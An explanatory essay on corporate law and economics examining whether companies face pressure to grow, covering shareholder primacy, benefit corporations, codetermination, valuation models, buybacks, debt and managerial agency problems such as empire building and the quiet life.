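Only shareholders elect directors, not workers, customers or neighbours, so a duty to shareholders can shape what directors do even if courts rarely enforce it. In a 2015 article, *The Dangers of Denial*, Strine argued that people who ignore this imbalance mislead anyone hoping that boards will voluntarily put other groups first.

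Directors who disappoint shareholders may lose their seats, or a bidder may buy the company at a low price and replace them. Pay also gives executives a reason to please shareholders, even without a court order. A chief executive who holds $50 million of the company's shares loses $5 million if a generous wage policy lowers the share price by a tenth. Craigslist could ignore such pressures because Newmark and Buckmaster held 71.6 percent of the shares after the 2004 sale and had agreed to vote each other onto the board. Most executives of large listed companies have no comparable protection.

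A director who thinks the law requires maximum profit will behave much as if it did. Stout's own education suggests how such a doctrine can spread through the teaching of lawyers and managers, regardless of what courts have ruled.

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, seemed to break with the doctrine. Its statement, signed by 181 of them, committed members to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lipshaw (2020), in *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes*, reports that the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page considered the statement more media spin than substance, made with a possible Elizabeth Warren presidency in mind.

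To test whether signing the statement reflected a real change, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked signatory companies who had approved the decision for *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). A major change in a company's purpose would normally go to its board, but 47 of the 48 companies that replied said their board had not approved the decision. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they read the governance documents of more than 100 signatories that were U.S. public companies. Those that had revised their governance guidelines generally did not improve the status of groups other than shareholders. Most of the signatories that faced shareholder proposals about the statement said it required no change.

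Most signatories didn't answer the first survey, and documents are a poor measure of how a company treats its staff. A company that already treated workers well would also have had little to revise. Still, if the chief executives had meant to give up any shareholder value for other groups, some sign of it should have appeared in the rules their boards follow.

### A charter that allows less profit

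Owners who want directors to be free to give up profit can choose a different legal form. Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. The main provisions are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

| Section | Rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 362 | The charter must name at least one specific benefit to people or interests other than shareholders as such | Which benefit, and how ambitious it is |
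| 365(a) | The board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit | How much weight each gets |
| 365(b) | An informed and disinterested decision meets the directors' duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it | Almost any reasonable balance |
| 365(c) | Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, and a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict | The charter can be stricter about failures to balance |
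| 366 | The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years | Public release, outside standards and certification |
| 367 | Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balance | Whether they want to |

The people the company is meant to benefit can't sue, and Section 365(b) states that directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only investors can sue, and they have the least reason to complain that profits are too high. They would need $2 billion of shares between them in an unlisted company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million in a listed company of the same value.

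The form therefore permits restraint but does not guarantee it. In a public benefit corporation, Newmark and Buckmaster could have weighed users' interests for their own sake, without having to present free listings as a route to profit. A board with other priorities could give nearly all the weight to shareholders and probably still satisfy the same section of the statute. Shareholders still elect the directors, and unless the charter provides otherwise, holders of a majority of the shares can vote to convert the company back into an ordinary corporation.

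### Workers on the board

German law goes further by giving workers votes on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a large company's managers. Under this system, called codetermination, employees fill a third of the board's seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. Shareholders can still prevail in the larger companies because they can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

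In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested whether such boards spend profits on wages and let investment decline, as one might expect. They used a change in the law. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to keep a third of their board seats for workers whatever their size, while those founded afterwards with fewer than 500 employees did not. They compared companies founded just before and just after the cut-off, which should have been similar in other ways.

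Companies with worker directors did not pay comparable workers higher wages. They built up more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. The study found no clear effect on profitability. Workers who expect to stay with a company have their own reasons to want it to invest, so giving them board seats won't necessarily curb its growth.

Equal representation may cost shareholders more. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that German companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31 percent discount to those where workers held a third. Which rule applies depends on company size, so the two groups differed in more than their boards. The 1994 comparison is a cleaner test, but it covers only companies where shareholders could outvote the workers two to one.

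## How investors and lenders press for growth

Investors reprice a listed company every trading day, and much of what they pay for is profit it has yet to earn. A board's decision to aim for slower growth can therefore halve the company's market value, even if no court would question that decision. But since investors value growth for the profit it brings, they should want it only up to a point, after which they do better if the company stops expanding and pays them the money.

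### What a share price assumes

A share is worth the present value of the dividends that investors expect from it. Suppose the next annual dividend is D, dividends grow at a rate g forever after, and investors require a yearly return of r. The present value is then D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ and so on. If g is smaller than r, the sum comes to

P = D / (r − g)

Economists call this the Gordon growth model, after Myron Gordon. He and Rosenthal later argued that firms must grow to survive. The table applies the model to a company whose next dividend is $4 a share and whose investors require an 8 percent return.

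| Expected growth | Share price | Price if expected growth drops by half a point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $47 | 6% |
| 4% | $100 | $89 | 11% |
| 6% | $200 | $160 | 20% |

If investors expected 6 percent growth and learn that it will be 4 percent, the share price halves, even though the company is still growing and the next dividend is still $4. If they learn instead that growth will stop, the price falls by three quarters.

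Shares in growing and non-growing companies can offer the same return, so a higher price for the growing company doesn't prove that investors prefer growth. Someone who pays $200 for the fast-growing share gets a 2 percent dividend and expects the price to rise by 6 percent, for a total return of 8 percent. Someone who pays $50 for the share without growth also gets 8 percent, all of it in dividends. Investors lose when a company falls short of the growth they paid for, so a company that nobody expected to grow can stay the same size without disappointing them.

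A fall in the share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money, even though it takes no cash out of the company. A company worth $200 million can raise $20 million by giving new shareholders 9 percent of the business. If its value falls to $100 million, it has to give them 17 percent. Executives who hold shares also lose wealth, and a bidder can buy the company for less. A profitable company can ignore most of these effects if it needs no new capital and its founder controls the votes.

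No company can grow faster than the economy forever. If a company starts at a thousandth the size of the economy and grows by 8 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent, it will be as large as the entire economy after about 146 years. Sensible investors expect every fast-growing company to slow down eventually, and its share price falls only if the slowdown comes sooner than they thought.

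### Growth that makes shareholders poorer

The table treats growth as free, since the next dividend is $4 however fast the company grows. Most companies have to pay for growth out of retained earnings. Suppose a company will earn $8 a share next year, reinvests a fraction b of its earnings every year, and earns a return R on the new investment. The next dividend is then 8(1 − b), and growth is b × R, so the price is

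P = 8(1 − b) / (r − bR)

With a required return of 8 percent, this gives the following prices.

| Return on new investment | Share of earnings reinvested | Next dividend | Growth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None made | 0 | $8 | 0% | $100 |
| 8% | One quarter | $6 | 2% | $100 |
| 8% | One half | $4 | 4% | $100 |
| 16% | One quarter | $6 | 4% | $150 |
| 4% | One half | $4 | 2% | $67 |

When new investment earns the 8 percent that investors require, the price is $100 at any rate of reinvestment below 100 percent. Growth adds value only if new investment earns more than 8 percent. Two of the companies in the table grow by 4 percent a year, but one is worth 50 percent more than the other.

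The company that invests at 4 percent would be worth $100 instead of $67 if it stopped growing and paid out all its earnings. If it kept growing, it might still look successful from outside, because after about 20 years its price would have risen to $100 and its earnings to $12 a share. But its shareholders would have received dividends that rose from $4 to $6, when they could have had $8 every year. Managers may still prefer the larger company, which is the concern behind the economist Michael Jensen's theory of free cash flow.

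Real companies have a range of projects, and the later ones are usually worse. A company that served its investors would take every project expected to return more than 8 percent and pay out the rest of its money. Even investors who value each extra dollar as much as the last would want it to stop investing at that point.

### Quarterly targets

Investors can't observe a company's long-run growth rate, so they look for signs of it in each quarter's earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives about how they respond to this scrutiny. Seventy-eight percent admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. To reach an earnings target, about 80 percent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half would delay a new project even if the delay sacrificed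 some value. They preferred these measures to adjusting the reported figures in ways that accounting rules allow.

The executives feared that investors would see a small miss as a sign of larger hidden problems. Based on the first table, if a miss makes investors cut their growth forecast by half a percentage point, a $200 share loses $40. An executive might well give up a project worth $1 a share to avoid that loss. Rajgopal said that finance chiefs dislike the system but are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs", according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

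I'd call this pressure for predictable earnings more than for growth. Executives rated the company's own earnings in the same quarter of the previous year as the most important benchmark, and a company can match those without growing. Cutting research to match them makes later growth less likely. The survey is also weaker evidence than a measurement of what companies lost, because it recorded what executives were willing to do.

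### Listed and private companies

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, compared listed companies in the United States with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Its data on private companies covered around 300,000 sets of annual accounts between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested substantially more relative to their assets, and their investment responded more strongly when their opportunities improved. If the stock market pushed companies to expand, the listed companies should have invested more.

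Listed and private companies differ in many ways, so the gap might have nothing to do with shareholders' impatience. Two results make impatience a more plausible explanation. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Companies that went public only so that existing owners could sell their shares also adjusted their investment less in response to opportunities after listing.

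By contrast, Naomi Feldman and colleagues found in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) that listed American companies invest more overall than private ones, particularly in research and development. They used tax returns, reweighted to make the two groups comparable. Companies shifted their investment towards research after going public and cut it back after going private.

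The definition of investment may explain part of the disagreement. Building a factory adds to a company's assets, but accountants mostly treat research as an expense, so a study that measures investment by changes in assets will miss much of the spending on research. A stock market listing exposes managers to quarterly judgement, but it also gives the company access to shareholders who can spread the risk of projects that no bank would finance. It is hard to conclude from this evidence that listing makes companies in general more eager to grow.

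### Funds that need a giant

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and usually have about ten years to sell them and return the money to the funds' own investors. Most of the stakes do badly. *In Praise of Failure* (2016), by Benedict Evans, then at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the record of Horsley Bridge, which invests in such funds. Of more than 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014, about half returned less than they had cost. Around 6 percent returned at least ten times their cost and produced about 60 percent of the total returns.

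Suppose a $200 million fund puts $8 million into each of 25 companies and aims to triple its money, to $600 million. If 13 of the companies fail completely and 11 return twice what the fund paid, the fund has $176 million. The last company must then return $424 million, or 53 times the fund's investment in it. If the fund owns 15 percent of that company when it sells, the company has to be worth about $2.8 billion. The fund doesn't know in advance which company this will be, so it wants every company it backs to try to grow that large.

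This can set the fund against a founder. For example, a company might have to choose between selling itself now for $100 million and continuing to expand, with a 10 percent chance of being worth $2 billion and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. The fund's 15 percent stake would bring it $15 million from the sale or an expected $30 million from expansion. A founder who owns half the company would get $50 million from the sale. If that founder has $1 million of other wealth and a logarithmic value curve, expansion is worth only about as much to them as a certain gain of $1 million.

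The founder may not be free to choose. Investors often take board seats and the right to block important decisions. They invest in rounds, and a start-up that spends more than it earns will close when the money runs out unless it can show enough growth to attract the next round. For such a company, growth is close to an imperative in Richters and Siemoneit's strict sense. But the founders accepted this pressure when they chose a plan that depended on outside money, and only a small minority of firms ever take venture capital.

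### The cash that companies hand back

Large listed companies return enormous sums to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, in which a company buys back its own shares. If these companies wanted size above all, they would keep their profits instead.

Worldwide dividends reached a record $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to Investment Week's *Financial sector drives global dividends to record $2.1trn in 2025*. Global buybacks rose 8.4 percent to $1.46 trillion in the same year, according to RankiaPro's *Global buybacks towards a new record*. S&P Dow Jones Indices reports that buybacks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 7.4 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024 (*S&P 500 Q4 2024 Buybacks Increase 7.4%*, 2025) and 6.2 percent, to $249.0 billion, in the third quarter of 2025 (*S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*).

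| Companies and period | Dividends | Buybacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies worldwide, 2025 | $2.1 trillion | $1.46 trillion | about $3.6 trillion |
| S&P 500, calendar 2024 | $630 billion | $943 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| S&P 500, 12 months to September 2025 | $665 billion | $1.02 trillion | $1.69 trillion |

S&P 500 companies bought back $825 billion of shares in the first three quarters of 2026, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). Apple, JPMorgan and Visa are among the companies that have reduced their share count by at least 1 percent in nine or more of the past ten years.

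These payments are strong evidence that companies don't reinvest everything they can, but poor evidence that they are content. Under the valuation formula, a company that has run out of projects earning 8 percent should buy back shares, however much more its owners want. Buybacks also help executives reach their targets. If a company earns $100 million and has 100 million shares, buying back 5 million of them raises earnings per share from $1.00 to $1.05 without any growth in the business.

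Companies can also cut payouts quickly when they see a better use for the money. 李 (2026) reports in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购* that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle returned 9.3 percent of their operating cash flow to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27.4 percent a year earlier. Their capital spending doubled to $557 billion, mostly because of AI, and exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in records going back to 2011. They cut buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion, but raised dividends from $33.9 billion to $37 billion.

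This split between dividends and buybacks is typical. Jane Shoemake, a portfolio manager quoted in Janus Henderson's *Global Dividends Rise 10.1% in Q1 2026 as Buybacks Begin to Soften* (2026), describes dividends as long-term decisions by the board and buybacks as more discretionary. Shareholders rely on the dividend, so a company that suddenly wants to expand will usually cut the buyback first. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending by large American companies exceeded their dividends and buybacks combined for the first time since 2021.

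### What lenders want

Lenders care about reliable payment. Suppose a company owes $100 million at 6 percent interest and makes $10 million a year before interest. It can pay the $6 million a year in interest indefinitely without growing, and replace each loan when it falls due. Its lenders have little to gain from expansion and may try to prevent it, as Revlon's noteholders did by limiting new borrowing.

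Debt makes it more dangerous for a company to shrink. If a company makes $10 million a year before interest and owes $6 million in interest, halving its profit would leave it $1 million short of its interest bill. The same company without debt would still make $5 million a year. Managers of an indebted company may therefore seek growth as a margin of safety, although repaying some of the debt would also give them one.

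A company has to grow if it has borrowed against profits that it doesn't yet make. For example, a company that makes $4 million a year before interest might borrow to build a plant that it expects to raise that to $10 million. If the interest is $6 million a year, the company has to increase its profits by at least $2 million or default. The need to grow comes from the plan that the loan paid for, and ends once profits cover the interest.

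### Does money itself require growth?

Some economists argue that debt creates a growth imperative for the whole economy, even if no single firm notices it. Most money consists of bank deposits, and a bank creates a new deposit when it makes a loan. In the popular version of the argument, a bank that lends $100 at 5 percent creates the $100 but not the $5 of interest. Borrowers as a group can then pay the interest only if somebody takes out another loan, so debt has to keep growing, and the economy has to grow with it.

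This argument is incomplete because the bank pays the interest to its staff and shareholders, who spend it on what the borrowers sell. The same $5 can come back to the borrowers, who use it to pay the next year's interest.

In *Is There a Growth Imperative in Capitalist Economies?* (2009), the economist Mathias Binswanger argues that firms as a group can make profits year after year only if new bank loans keep adding to the flow of money, which requires the economy to grow at some minimum rate above zero. This is because firms have to pay for production before they can sell what they make, and because banks keep part of their profit as capital instead of returning it to firms as spending. Below the minimum rate, firms make losses, some go bankrupt, and the economy contracts.

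Suppose firms owe a bank $100 and pay it $5 of interest a year. The bank pays out $4 and keeps $1, so $99 is left in circulation after one year and $90 after ten, while the firms still owe $100. The bank could offset this leak by lending another $1 a year, but then the debt and the interest on it would grow.

The weak point is the assumption that the bank goes on keeping money. Banks hold capital to absorb losses on their loans, so the amount they need depends on how much they have lent. If capital of 10 percent is enough, this bank has what it needs after ten years. It can then pay out all its profit, and the firms can go on paying interest with $90 in circulation and no growth. Losses on bad loans don't shrink circulation further, because a bank that keeps $1 of profit to replace a $1 loss can lend that dollar out again. Real banks keep adding to their capital largely because their lending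 keeps growing, so their retained profit is as much a result of growth as a cause of it. The ten years of shrinking circulation could still hurt firms, which would be selling less while owing the same amount.

### Interest in an economy that stands still

Tim Jackson and Peter Victor tested the argument with a simulated economy in *Does Credit Create a "Growth Imperative"?* (2015). Their model tracks what households, firms, banks and the government earn, spend and owe, and counts every payment by one as income for another. They found that the economy could settle into a nearly stationary state while borrowers went on paying interest, so neither bank lending nor interest was enough by itself to require growth.

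Richters and Siemoneit likewise argue that a stationary economy is possible with positive interest rates. Whether it occurs depends on what people with savings do with their income. Suppose households receive $100 a year, including interest, and spend $80 plus 5 percent of their wealth. With wealth of $200, they spend $90 and save $10, so somebody else has to borrow or invest that $10. Once their wealth reaches $400, they spend the full $100 and stop saving. Debts can then stop growing, even though households still receive interest.

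If the households spent nothing out of their wealth, they would save $20 every year however rich they became. Their claims on everyone else would then grow without end, and production would have to grow too for those claims to remain payable. The savers are the insatiable ones in this example. An economy of such people would have trouble staying the same size even at an interest rate of zero.

A simulation can refute the claim that interest makes a stationary economy impossible, but it is harder to tell whether a real economy could stop growing without a long recession. Firms and households have signed contracts expecting growth, and without it many would be in the position of a company that borrowed against future profits and then did not earn them.

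Richters and Siemoneit (2019), in *Growth imperatives*, sort arguments in the wider debate by how much coercion they involve, from free will upward, and by whether they apply to firms, households or nation states. Share-price pressure falls near the free-will end for a profitable company, which can disappoint investors and keep operating. Richters and Siemoneit place new technology at the coercive end because it forces firms and households to keep investing in greater efficiency. As new methods replace workers, governments seek growth to prevent unemployment.

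Having to invest in new technology can also force a firm to grow. Suppose ten firms sell 300 units each, and a new machine costs $1,000 a year and saves $2 on every unit. The machine saves money overall only for a firm that sells more than 500 units. If one firm expands to that size and cuts its price, the others must also expand, merge, or find customers who will pay extra for something different. If total sales stay at 3,000 units, at most five firms can sell more than 500 each, so at least half of the original ten can't survive by growing.

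## What managers want: larger firms or less effort

Shareholders own a listed company, but salaried managers decide whether it opens a plant, buys a rival or raises wages. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this separation of ownership from control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They found that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American corporations because the shareholders were so scattered. Managers' own stakes are usually small. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large listed companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of their company's shares.

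Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe managers as agents, people engaged to act and make some decisions on behalf of others. Agents have wants of their own, so owners spend money on watching them, and agents spend money on reassuring the owners. Some loss still remains, and Jensen and Meckling call the sum of this loss and both kinds of spending "agency costs".

Suppose a company jet costs $1 million and using it is worth $300,000 to the manager. A manager who owned the whole company wouldn't buy it, but one who owned a tenth would, because their share of the cost would be only $100,000. The same reasoning applies to effort. Suppose closing an outdated plant would add $1 million to the company's value, but the manager would want $300,000 to put up with months of quarrels over it. A sole owner would close the plant, while a manager with a tenth of the shares would leave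 it open.

So a manager's small stake in a company can lead it either to spend too much or to do too little. Adam Smith expected both in 1776, when he wrote, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling quote, that "negligence and profusion" must prevail where directors manage other people's money. Jensen and Meckling also warn against treating a firm as a person with intentions, since its behaviour, like a market's, results from many people's conflicting aims. Whether a company acts insatiably therefore depends partly on whether its managers care more about running a larger firm or having a quieter life.

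### Sales first, profit second

The economist William Baumol argued in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers of large firms try to maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to keep shareholders content and pay for investment.

The firm from the earlier example sells its product at $100 a unit and spends $1,000 + q² to make q units. Its highest possible profit is $1,500, which it earns by making 50 units. If its managers want the highest sales that still leave a profit of at least $1,000, they make 72 units. Sales rise from $5,000 to $7,200, and the owners give up about a third of their profit.

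Suppose the rent goes up by $400. A profit maximizer still makes 50 units, because the rent is the same at any output, and accepts a profit of $1,100. The sales maximizer has to cut output from 72 units to 60 to bring its profit back up to $1,000. Baumol's firm therefore wants profit only up to the minimum, and gives up any profit above that to increase its sales.

Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), assumed that managers pursue the firm's growth rate instead of its current sales. The threat of takeover limits them. Faster growth means taking on worse projects, which eventually lowers the share price, and a low share price attracts bidders who would run the company differently. The table applies the valuation formula from the discussion of investors to a company that will earn $8 a share next year and whose investors require an 8 percent return.

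| Share of earnings reinvested | Average return on new investment | Growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | $100 |
| 25% | 12% | 3% | $120 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | $133 |
| 75% | 8% | 6% | $100 |
| 90% | 7% | 6.3% | $47 |

Shareholders would choose 5 percent growth, but managers can push it to 6 percent if a bidder has to pay a third more than the current share price to win control. At 6 percent, a bidder would pay $133 for a share worth $133 under better management, and so gain nothing. At 6.3 percent, the bidder would pay about $63 and gain $70. If a poison pill or a new law tripled the cost of a bid, even 6.3 percent growth would be safe from a takeover. Marris's theory therefore predicts that managers will expand faster when takeovers become harder.

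One reason managers want larger firms is that larger firms tend to pay them more. In a 1988 review, Jensen, George Baker and Kevin Murphy reported that a company with 10 percent more sales typically pays its executives about 3 percent more. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million a year and owns 0.5 percent of a $10 billion company. If the company overpays by $100 million for a business that makes it 5 percent larger, the executive's shares lose $500,000. If pay follows the usual pattern, the executive earns about $150,000 more each year and recovers the loss in less than four years. An executive who owned 5 percent would lose $5 million and have little reason to make the deal.

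Larger companies may simply hire abler managers, in which case enlarging a company wouldn't by itself raise its managers' pay. But Murphy also found that changes in executives' pay follow growth in sales, which bears more directly on whether managers gain by enlarging their companies. Companies also often reward middle managers with promotion, and a company that isn't growing has few new posts to offer.

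### Oil companies with too much cash

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers' desire for larger firms is most costly in companies with a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this cash, but paying it out leaves managers with less to control and forces them to ask investors for money, and answer their questions, the next time they want to expand.

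Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. But consumption was falling, and the industry had more reserves and refineries than it needed. Managers kept exploring. According to estimates that he cites, each dollar the industry spent on finding and extending reserves in the early 1980s produced from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value. An oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more exploration, while other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment.

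The oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and the office equipment company Vydec. Jensen counts these purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he accepts that some of the buyers were unlucky.

In his account, takeovers ended much of the waste. Three oil mergers brought shareholders more than $17 billion, and the mere threat of a bid led Phillips and Unocal to restructure. Debt can have a similar effect. Managers who promise higher dividends can later cut them, but if they borrow to buy back shares, lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court when it misses a payment. To avoid that, the managers have to find the cash, usually by cutting projects.

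The continued drilling is ambiguous evidence that managers wanted their firms to grow. Jensen himself notes that cutting back threatens the careers of the people involved, so managers may have kept exploring because stopping was unpleasant. The purchase of a retailer is harder to explain that way.

Acquisitions in general have a better record than those of the oil companies. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), found that American acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of deals made from 1998 to 2001. That was 12 cents per dollar spent, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. A small number of very large deals by highly valued companies caused the later losses, and without those deals the acquirers' shareholders would have gained. Some managers do build empires at their owners' expense, and a few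 can destroy a great deal of money, but these figures don't show that the typical manager does this.

### The quiet life

In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A manager whose company faces little competition can take some of the benefit as an easier job instead of money.

In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting waste X-inefficiency, the gap between what a firm produces from its workers and equipment and what it could produce from them. One of his examples came from an observer who had visited two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, labour productivity at one had been nearly double that at the other. Then new managers took over the less productive refinery, and it began to improve spectacularly with the same workers.

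State antitakeover laws let Bertrand and Mullainathan test whether managers were more tempted by larger firms or by less effort. Takeovers had become a serious threat by the mid-1980s. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counts 36 deals worth more than $1 billion in 1985 alone, against seven in all the years before 1980. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws. For three to five years after a bidder bought a large stake, these laws barred it from merging with the target or selling the target's assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Many bidders had planned to pay for the purchase by selling those assets.

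Each state's law applied to companies incorporated there, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. They used about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

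| Outcome | Change after the law | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | +1.3% | $7.60 |
| White-collar wages | about +4% | – |
| Yearly chance of closing or selling a plant | −2.5 points | 9% |
| Yearly chance of opening or buying a plant | −1.9 points | 6–7% |
| Plant's productivity rank in its industry | −1.3 percentiles | – |
| Return on capital | −0.8 points | 21% |
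| Firm's plants, capital, employment and output | No clear change | – |

Once managers were safer from takeover, they opened and bought fewer plants, and they also closed and sold fewer. Managers who wanted to build empires should have opened and bought more. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers to avoid difficult decisions. Wages also rose, which fits this reading because higher pay can reduce conflict with staff. The only sign of empire building was in head offices and similar establishments, where white-collar employment grew by roughly a tenth.

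The productivity and closure effects appeared only after the laws passed and were largest two or more years later. That timing makes it less likely that struggling companies caused both the laws and the decline. The wage result is less robust, because it loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only companies in states that eventually passed such a law.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked which industries the extra slack appeared in. They measured competition by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 0.1 for ten equal firms and 0.5 for two. After the laws, companies' return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. They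 also looked for empire building and found none. Investment, asset growth and acquisitions did not change.

### Did the laws protect anyone?

Legal scholars doubt that managers needed these laws. A board can adopt a poison pill in a day, and Delaware's courts approved the device in 1985. Catan and Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, argue that finance researchers overlooked the defences companies already had. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, add that an earlier set of state laws had strongly protected most companies until the Supreme Court struck those laws down in 1982. Most companies were therefore already protected during much of the "before" period. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for the earlier laws and other defences, the effect of the later laws was no longer statistically significant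 for four of the seven company-level outcomes they examined.

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, found little reliable effect of business combination laws on the seven outcomes. The usual method compares companies that have just gained protection with all others, including some that gained it years earlier and may still be changing because of it. Baker removed the companies protected earlier from the comparison and followed each outcome year by year.

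Baker did not rerun the plant-level results on wages, openings, closures and productivity, so those may still hold. But if the laws barely changed the danger of a takeover, it is hard to explain why managers would have relaxed after them. The criticism also weakens the case against empire building. If managers felt no safer, they had no new freedom to expand, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence of whether they wanted to.

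Other evidence still suggests that managers don't generally want larger firms. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, used a different method and found that better-protected managers make fewer acquisitions, which are more likely to add value. The effects of protection also vary between companies. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, found that the laws led investors to value cash less at companies prone to the quiet life, but more at companies where protection made commitments to major trading partners more credible.

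### How well managers manage

Productivity differences between plants are evidence of slack that doesn't depend on takeover laws. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Part of that gap comes from measurement error and from differences in prices and equipment, but its size is hard to reconcile with the idea that every firm makes as much profit as it can.

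Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen tried to measure managers' role in firms' performance for *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracks production, sets targets and deals with poor performers. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive.

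Poor scores were more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed from father to eldest son. In later surveys, companies with scattered shareholders tended to score well, while firms run by their founders or the founders' families tended to score badly. This fits poorly with the theory that slack comes from the separation of ownership from control. A family that owns its whole firm bears all the profit lost to its own slack, yet many families seem either willing to accept the loss or unaware of it.

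### When each tendency wins

Strong competition leaves little room for either tendency, because a firm that earns just enough to survive can't pay for unprofitable growth or much comfort. Where competition is weak, slack appears to be more common than empire building. Slack shows up in ordinary firms across many industries, while the best evidence of empire building comes from companies with a lot of cash and few good projects, and from a small number of very large deals.

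A salary that depends little on results lets a manager take things easy, while pay that rises with sales rewards expansion even when the expansion loses money. Paying managers in shares encourages them to do what shareholders want, which means working harder and making fewer bad acquisitions. According to Baker, companies have adopted more share-based pay over the past three decades partly to bring managers' interests closer to shareholders'. Bebchuk and Fried caution that executives influence their own pay, so pay can be part of the agency problem as well as a remedy for it.

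Managers of the same company can want both a larger firm and less effort. A manager may avoid closing a bad plant because of the quarrels it would bring, yet enjoy the attention that comes with buying a glamorous rival. The larger head offices in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study seem to reflect both motives.

### Slack without satiation

Slack firms and contented firms both pass up profitable opportunities, but a contented firm would gain little from more money even if it came without effort, while managers of slack firms usually have plenty of uses for it. Gordon Donaldson, whom Jensen cites, studied 12 large American companies and concluded that their managers tried to maximize the total purchasing power at management's disposal, not the value of the firm. Managers like these want more resources but may dislike the work of getting them.

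Suppose a new plant would add $10 million a year to profit, and the manager gets a bonus of 0.1 percent of profit. An extra $10,000 a year may not be worth the long days the plant would require, so the manager doesn't build it. If the board raises the bonus to 2 percent, the plant is worth $200,000 a year to the same manager, who now builds it. The manager doesn't want money any more than before. If the company had instead won $10 million in a lawsuit, the manager would have quickly found a way to spend it.

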